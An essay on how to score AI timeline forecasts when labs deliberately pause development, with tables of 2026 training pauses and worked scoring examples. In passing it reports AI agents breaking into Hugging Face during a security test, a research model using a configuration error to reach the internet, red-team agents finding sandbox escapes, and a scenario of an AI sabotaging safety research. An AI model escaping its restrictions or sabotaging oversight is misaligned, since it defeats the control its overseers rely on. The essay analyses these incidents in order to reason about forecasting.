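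If 2027 ends without powerful AI, that should count only moderately against Kokotajlo, who gave it a 40% chance of arriving that year. Compared with a sceptic who gave it 5%, the odds in Kokotajlo's favour would fall by about a third (0.60/0.95 = 0.63). If it did arrive that year, those odds would rise eightfold.

Marcus also forecast dates. In November 2025 he wrote, without giving a probability, that AGI would not arrive in Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. He also said Kokotajlo now agreed with him that AGI would probably not arrive this decade, although Kokotajlo's median of around 2030 means close to even odds. Marcus will have been wrong about the date if AGI arrives in 2028 and right if it arrives in 2030, even if the rest of Kokotajlo's scenario happens as described.

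## Scoring AI timelines when development is deliberately slowed

On 10 November 2026, Lifland and colleagues forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". Twenty days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had put off training its next major model by at least six weeks. He called the delay "very substantial", according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

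Amodei was talking about how the delay hurt Anthropic in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But if the forecasters would also count six weeks at one company as substantial, their forecast became void within three weeks. The phrase doesn't specify a minimum length or how many companies would have to slow down.

### What other forecasters assume

In August the same group had made its forecasts conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible. Taken literally, that is a much stricter condition, because a company that stopped training for a day to fix a security hole would break it. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* called this approach more informative than trying to account for the likelihood of various levels of slowdown. That is true for a government deciding whether to intervene, because it needs to know what will happen if it doesn't.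 But someone planning a career needs the unconditional date, because whatever pauses occur will affect them.

Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, forecasts a risk instead of a date under a similar condition. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, and thinks the chance of an AI takeover would be something like 50% if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He hopes they will do better than that, and thinks they should probably slow down now.

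Other forecasts make no exception for pauses. Metaculus asks when the first general AI system will be devised, tested and publicly announced, so forecasters have to account for anything that might delay it. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts about AI, asked its panel in 2026 for a date on the condition that AGI arrives before 2100, so a pause that moved AGI from 2040 to 2045 would not void that forecast. Anthropic told the White House in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, without mentioning a slowdown. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed to the scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, listed government intervention as likely and noted that longer timelines leave more opportunities for it.

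Two people with identical beliefs can publish different numbers if only one of them accounts for a possible slowdown. If both see a 50% chance of SAR by the end of 2027 without a slowdown, and a 30% chance of a slowdown that would delay SAR past 2027, one may publish 50% and the other 35%.

### The pauses of 2026

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during a security test. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. The same month, Anthropic reported that it had paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks.

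OpenAI stopped again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models resumed on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. They found several ways out, which the company then closed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that one of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool.

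OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November instead. *2027*, by therandomarchivist, gives 17 November as the date of that model's safety documentation.

Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, from November to January 2027 to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. It will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by then. Smaller research projects are continuing. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and similar work and is moving more than 100 others. It is also testing a rule that nobody may use a new frontier model to improve the next generation until 14 days after the new model's training ends, although safety and security researchers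 may use it sooner.

| Start | Company | What it held back | For how long | Most it could cost that company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August or earlier | OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning | 2 weeks | 2 weeks |
| August or earlier | Anthropic | Riskier training environments | Several weeks | Unclear, since only some environments stopped |
| 20 September | OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | 11 days |
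| October | OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Until a successor came out in November | Perhaps nothing, if staff could still use the model |
| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least 6 weeks | 6 weeks or more |
| November | Anthropic | Using new models to improve the next ones | 14 days per model | 14 days per generation |

(The last column ignores knock-on effects, such as the time staff need to settle back into their old work.)

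Everything that happened before 10 November was already public when Lifland and colleagues published their forecast, so it can't excuse a miss. They relied heavily on METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace, which covers the period when Anthropic paused some of its training, so the trend they extrapolated already includes a little pausing.

The pretraining delay is a better candidate, but it probably doesn't amount to a substantial slowdown of AI as a whole. Suppose Anthropic would have built the first SAR in July 2027 and Google would have followed a month later. A six-week delay at Anthropic would then set the milestone back by only a month, because Google would build the first SAR instead. Google doesn't seem to have slowed down. Freedom Bunker counts four new frontier models from the company between mid-October and 18 November. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also reads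 Amodei as admitting that Anthropic is still racing.

Even if the whole industry had lost six weeks, a SAR that would otherwise have arrived on the last day of 2027 would arrive on 11 February 2028. If it arrives in June 2028, the forecasters need another explanation for the rest of the delay.

The law Amodei wants would matter more. It would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor. If a generation of models now takes four months and no work on the next one could happen during the wait, progress would slow to between 57% and 67% of its former pace. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep using older models. Amodei opposes a complete stop, which he calls "infeasible and undesirable," as quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Two members of Congress, Greg Casar and Bernie Sanders,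 have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, which would clearly count as a substantial slowdown.

### Is a pause an outside cause?

The argument for treating a pause as an outside delay is that somebody has to choose it. Lifland and colleagues model how computing power, researchers and AI's own help turn into better AI. Their model leaves out decisions by company boards and parliaments, and a good model of AI research would not predict how Congress votes. Amodei similarly argues that the risk of disaster from building AI is not fixed like the odds of a dice roll, because the outcome depends on what people decide to do. The forecasters also stated their condition in advance, whereas Tetlock's experts made excuses after their forecasts had failed.

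The argument against excusing forecasts that miss because of a pause is that pauses are a predictable consequence of the progress being forecast. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave as one reason for slowing down that AI had been advancing drastically fast since about the summer. OpenAI stopped training in September because a model had got onto the internet. Forecasters who expect AI to become much more capable in 2027 should also expect more incidents like that and more pauses after them, and should account for those pauses in their forecasts rather than treat them as bad luck.

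*AI 2027* includes a deliberate slowdown in one of its two endings. In his AXRP interview, Lifland describes the point where the scenario splits. The company finds signs that its AI is sabotaging safety research, an employee leaks the evidence to the *New York Times*, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. These forecasters can therefore hardly call a pause unforeseeable.

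The AI 2027 forecasters can reply that the slowdown in their scenario would not have delayed the milestones now in dispute, because it comes after AI has automated coding and gives the company only a few months to make its systems safer. They also thought the other ending, in which the race continues, was more likely. When they tried to write a longer slowdown that ended well, they couldn't find political assumptions that seemed realistic. That is some evidence that in 2025 they gave a long pause a low probability, though they could have published the number.

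Critics can also point out that the forecasters want the pause that would void their forecast. In the November update, they called it "incredibly urgent" to pause or substantially pace frontier development, ideally through an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. They had already published Plan A, a year-by-year account of how they would like events to go until 2040. Its central element is a joint system of AI regulation with China, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

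A forecaster can reasonably predict when an AI milestone will arrive and also recommend slowing development, just as a doctor can say that a patient will probably have a heart attack without treatment and also recommend the treatment. But if every patient takes the treatment, nobody can check whether the doctor was right about what would have happened without it.

In theory, scoring forecasts only when no slowdown occurs can reward exaggeration. Suppose a forecaster believes that SAR has a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 if nobody slows down, and that there is a 20% chance of a slowdown. The forecast has an 80% chance of being scored, so reporting 50% gives an expected Brier penalty of 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20. Now suppose that reporting 80% would frighten governments enough to raise the chance of a slowdown to 50%. The expected penalty would then fall to 0.5 × 0.34 = 0.17, because the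 forecast would be less likely to be scored.

Publishing an unconditional forecast makes this harder. To keep the date frightening, the forecaster would have to claim that a slowdown was still unlikely, which would give an unconditional chance of about 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%. If a slowdown is now as likely as not, that forecast has an expected penalty of 0.34, compared with 0.24 for the honest forecast of 40%. There is no sign that Lifland and colleagues did this. Kokotajlo moved his dates later during 2025, when earlier ones would have been more alarming.

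Whether a pause is a fair excuse depends on what the forecaster published. A pause voids a forecast only if the forecast excluded slowdowns in advance and the pause was long and widespread enough to matter. Anthropic has the weakest claim to this excuse because it gave a date without conditions and then chose to delay its own work. Even if it had good reasons for the delay, the date was still wrong.

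A pause also doesn't confirm the forecast it interrupts. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* quotes Amodei as writing that no security incident had prompted the delay and that the company had acted proactively. People can pause because they fear a forecast is right, which shows only that they believed it. An observed incident did prompt OpenAI's September pause, but getting past a faulty internet restriction takes far less capability than replacing a company's researchers.

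If a government stopped development because its inspectors had found that SAR was weeks away, that finding would support the forecasts with early dates. Scoring the forecasts only up to the pause would leave out this evidence and favour the sceptics. The same bias arises when courts stop only the plants that are about to open.

### Delays that are neither technical nor deliberate

Some delays are hard to classify because a company chose them for a technical reason. Brendan Halstead, one of the August forecasters, thought it plausible that AI's alignment and judgement would limit progress towards the Automated Coder more than its narrow technical skill. If so, a company that delays training to improve alignment may be doing work that the Automated Coder requires. Anthropic's six weeks are partly this kind of delay. The time Anthropic spends protecting the model from theft looks more like a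 deliberate slowdown, since a model works just as well if its weights are badly guarded.

A forecast that misses because of a shortage of chips or electricity should normally count as wrong. The AI Futures Project's model takes the growth of computing power as an input, and Halstead wrote in August that these figures were rough and dated from the previous December. If companies can't get enough chips, the model had the wrong input, and the forecast should be scored as it stands. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* assumed that training compute would not increase after AI had automated coding, so a shortage that only stopped computing power from growing would not excuse a miss.

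Delays caused by war are harder to score. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and a blockade could delay AI by years. Under the November wording, the forecast would probably still count, because nobody would have blockaded Taiwan in order to slow AI down. The August wording is ambiguous, because one could argue either that AI was still advancing as fast as was feasible with the remaining chips, or that a blockade is not a technical limit. A forecaster who wants to exclude wars therefore has to say so in the forecast.

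The definition of a milestone can also change while people debate the delay. In 2025 the *Takeoff Forecast* defined a SAR as an AI that can do the job of the best human AI researcher. By November 2026 the test was whether a company would prefer the AI to a team of top human researchers. An AI slightly worse than the best human researcher might fail the first test but pass the second if it ran as a million copies.

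Lifland's dates for automated coding have a similar problem, because they are for different milestones. At the time of *AI 2027*, his median for a "superhuman coder" was 2030. In August 2026, his median for an Automated Coder, which he describes as somewhat weaker, was January 2030. Giving the same date for an easier milestone suggests that he had come to expect the superhuman coder a little later.

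### Redwood Research's test of "early 2027"

Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 was vague enough that people could have argued about it for years. In late 2025 a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to turn it into something that could fail. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* starts from Amodei's own descriptions, such as AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, and infers three things that such a system could do:

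- carry out AI research and development with little or no human help, at least about as fast as people do
- do nearly all the remote scientific work at any one company in most relevant fields
- do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely

The prediction fails if, at the start of July 2027, AI obviously can't do any of these. The author expected the first to be the easiest to judge, at least for people who work at AI companies. The public might have to wait longer to judge it if a company kept its best system to itself.

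Anthropic had given no probability. Some of its statements ("we expect") sounded like more than 50%, while others ("could") sounded more like 25%. The author assumed 50% and wrote that one miss at those odds shouldn't change anyone's view of Anthropic much, although its leaders should admit the miss. The author's own estimate was about 6%.

July 2027 was too late to be much use as a warning, so the author also worked out what the world should look like before then. He or she compressed the events of *AI 2027* into 60% of the time and counted backwards from March 2027.

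| By | How much faster engineers work with AI | What AI can do at the company |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | Usually completes tasks that take an engineer a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Usually completes tasks that take two weeks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times | Usually completes tasks that take many months |
| December 2026 | Much faster than people alone | Does all or nearly all research engineering |
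| February 2027 | Not needed | Does all or nearly all AI research and development |

These markers had given mixed results by December 2026. Anthropic's staff estimated in April that AI was making them about four times as fast at coding, ahead of the June marker, though people tend to overestimate such figures. OpenAI's agents appeared to be far behind the table on task length, since they still failed at most research tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI's tasks may be harder than Anthropic's, but they are nowhere near many months long. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei wrote on 30 November that AI could not yet build its successor without people.

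One badly chosen marker was AI's ability to manage enormous software projects that are easy to check, such as rewriting a compiler from scratch. The author had expected this only a month or two before AI automated research engineering. The author's later post for Redwood Research, *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, reported that AI could often do such projects already. The author had expected AI's time horizon on these tasks to be about 4 times as long as on METR's tests, but it was about 20 times as long. This led the author to expect faster progress that year. It also means that completing a large, easily checked project is weak evidence that AI can do an engineer's ordinary work. Randomly chosen tasks from inside a company would be a better marker.

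The test makes no allowance for a slowdown, which is right for a prediction that didn't include one. To check whether Anthropic's delay caused the prediction to fail, a scorer could give a second verdict on 12 August 2027, six weeks after the first. If AI research still needed people then, the delay would not explain the failure.

### A record for one AI forecast

Redwood's test has a fixed milestone, a date and markers, but only one assumed probability. A fuller record can distinguish a pause from slow progress. The record below uses Kokotajlo's August dates for the Automated Coder, the AI that a leading company would keep even if that meant laying off its software engineers. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives these dates on the condition that nothing slows AI down. The record relaxes that condition to "no substantial slowdown", and its other entries are invented or worked out for the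 example.

| Entry | What the forecaster writes down |
|---|---|
| Milestone | Automated Coder, in the wording of August 2026 |
| Judge | Three named people with access to the companies' internal systems, deciding by majority |
| Dates without a substantial slowdown | 10% by January 2027, 50% by November 2027, 90% by April 2030 |
| What counts as substantial | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each stop training new frontier models for at least 90 days in total, or a law makes all three wait at least 60 days before using each new model for research |
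| Chance of such a slowdown before the milestone or the end of 2028, whichever comes first | 25% |
| Dates overall | 10% by January 2027, 50% by May 2028, 90% by October 2030 |
| Markers | AI makes programmers 3 times as fast by December 2026, 5 times by March 2027 and 9 times by July 2027 |

No company is likely to face the choice that defines the milestone, so judges would have to decide whether it has been reached. They would need to see how engineers work in practice. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic has promised "employee-like" access to six members of METR's staff. But such access depends on company policy, and Anthropic could not grant it at OpenAI or Google.

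The slowdown has to affect all three companies because otherwise one could reach the milestone while the others wait. None of the 2026 pauses would count. Any threshold creates a sharp cutoff, and the forecast would still stand if the companies stopped for 89 days. The overall dates reduce this problem because they are scored whatever happens.

The overall median is six months later than the other median, which is roughly the effect of a 25% chance of a one-year stoppage starting in early 2027. The markers come from the August calculation that used a doubling time of 3.6 months and gave November 2027.

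The scorer can use the same kind of penalty as for the power plant's 10% dates. The penalty for the 10% date is 10% of the gap in months if the milestone arrives after it, the penalty for the 90% date is 10% of the gap if the milestone arrives before it, and the penalty for the median is half the gap in either direction. If the milestone arrives in November 2028 with no pause, the total penalty for the first set of dates is therefore 0.10 × 22 + 0.50 × 12 + 0.10 × 17 = 9.9 months.

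| Lower is better | November 2027 | November 2028, after a one-year pause | November 2028, no pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates without a slowdown | 3.9 months | Void | 9.9 months |
| Dates overall | 7.5 months | 7.5 months | 7.5 months |
| 25% chance of a slowdown (Brier score) | 0.06 | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| Markers | On schedule | On schedule until the pause | Probably late from early 2027 |

The overall dates get the same score each time because their median falls halfway between the two arrival dates. Anyone who saw only that row could not tell good forecasting from bad. The other rows show what went wrong. If there was a pause, the forecaster loses points for thinking a slowdown unlikely, but not for misjudging the technology. If there was no pause, the forecaster was too early.

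In the third column, the markers would probably have shown this long before November 2027. If progress was slow throughout, programmers would have become five times as fast in about September 2027 instead of March. These markers depend on good measurements, and staff surveys are poor ones. Zvi reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI suggested another way of tracking progress by publishing its base models' perplexity (a measure of how badly they predict text) over time and asking other companies to do the same. If they did, a scorer could see whether a pause had stopped models from improving.

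The scorer can also learn from the voided forecast by subtracting the pause from the arrival date, as with the power plant. An arrival in November 2028 after a year's pause becomes November 2027, and the score is again 3.9 months. The scorer should label this score an estimate, because companies may keep improving their methods while they aren't training large models.

Subtracting a pause can change which forecaster scores better. Halstead's median for the Automated Coder was January 2029. If the Automated Coder arrives in November 2028 without a pause, the penalty is 1 month for his median and 6 months for Kokotajlo's. If it arrives on that date after a year's pause and the scorer subtracts that year, the penalty is 7 months for Halstead's median and zero for Kokotajlo's. Lifland's 90% date, October 2070, would add about 50 months to his penalty in either case and outweigh everything else,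 so the record should also name a year, such as 2040, after which all dates count as the same.

If AI arrives later than Kokotajlo predicted without a pause in development, he should still lose only a limited amount of credibility. Zvi, in *AI #194*, compares this to the credibility the forecaster Nate Silver would have lost if Hillary Clinton had won the 2016 election. Silver had given Donald Trump a real chance when others were 99% sure Clinton would win.

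If a ban were permanent, the dates that assumed no slowdown would stay void, because nobody would find out when the Automated Coder would have arrived if companies had been free to build it. The scorer could still check the 25% against the fact that a slowdown had happened, and count the overall dates as too early once they had passed.
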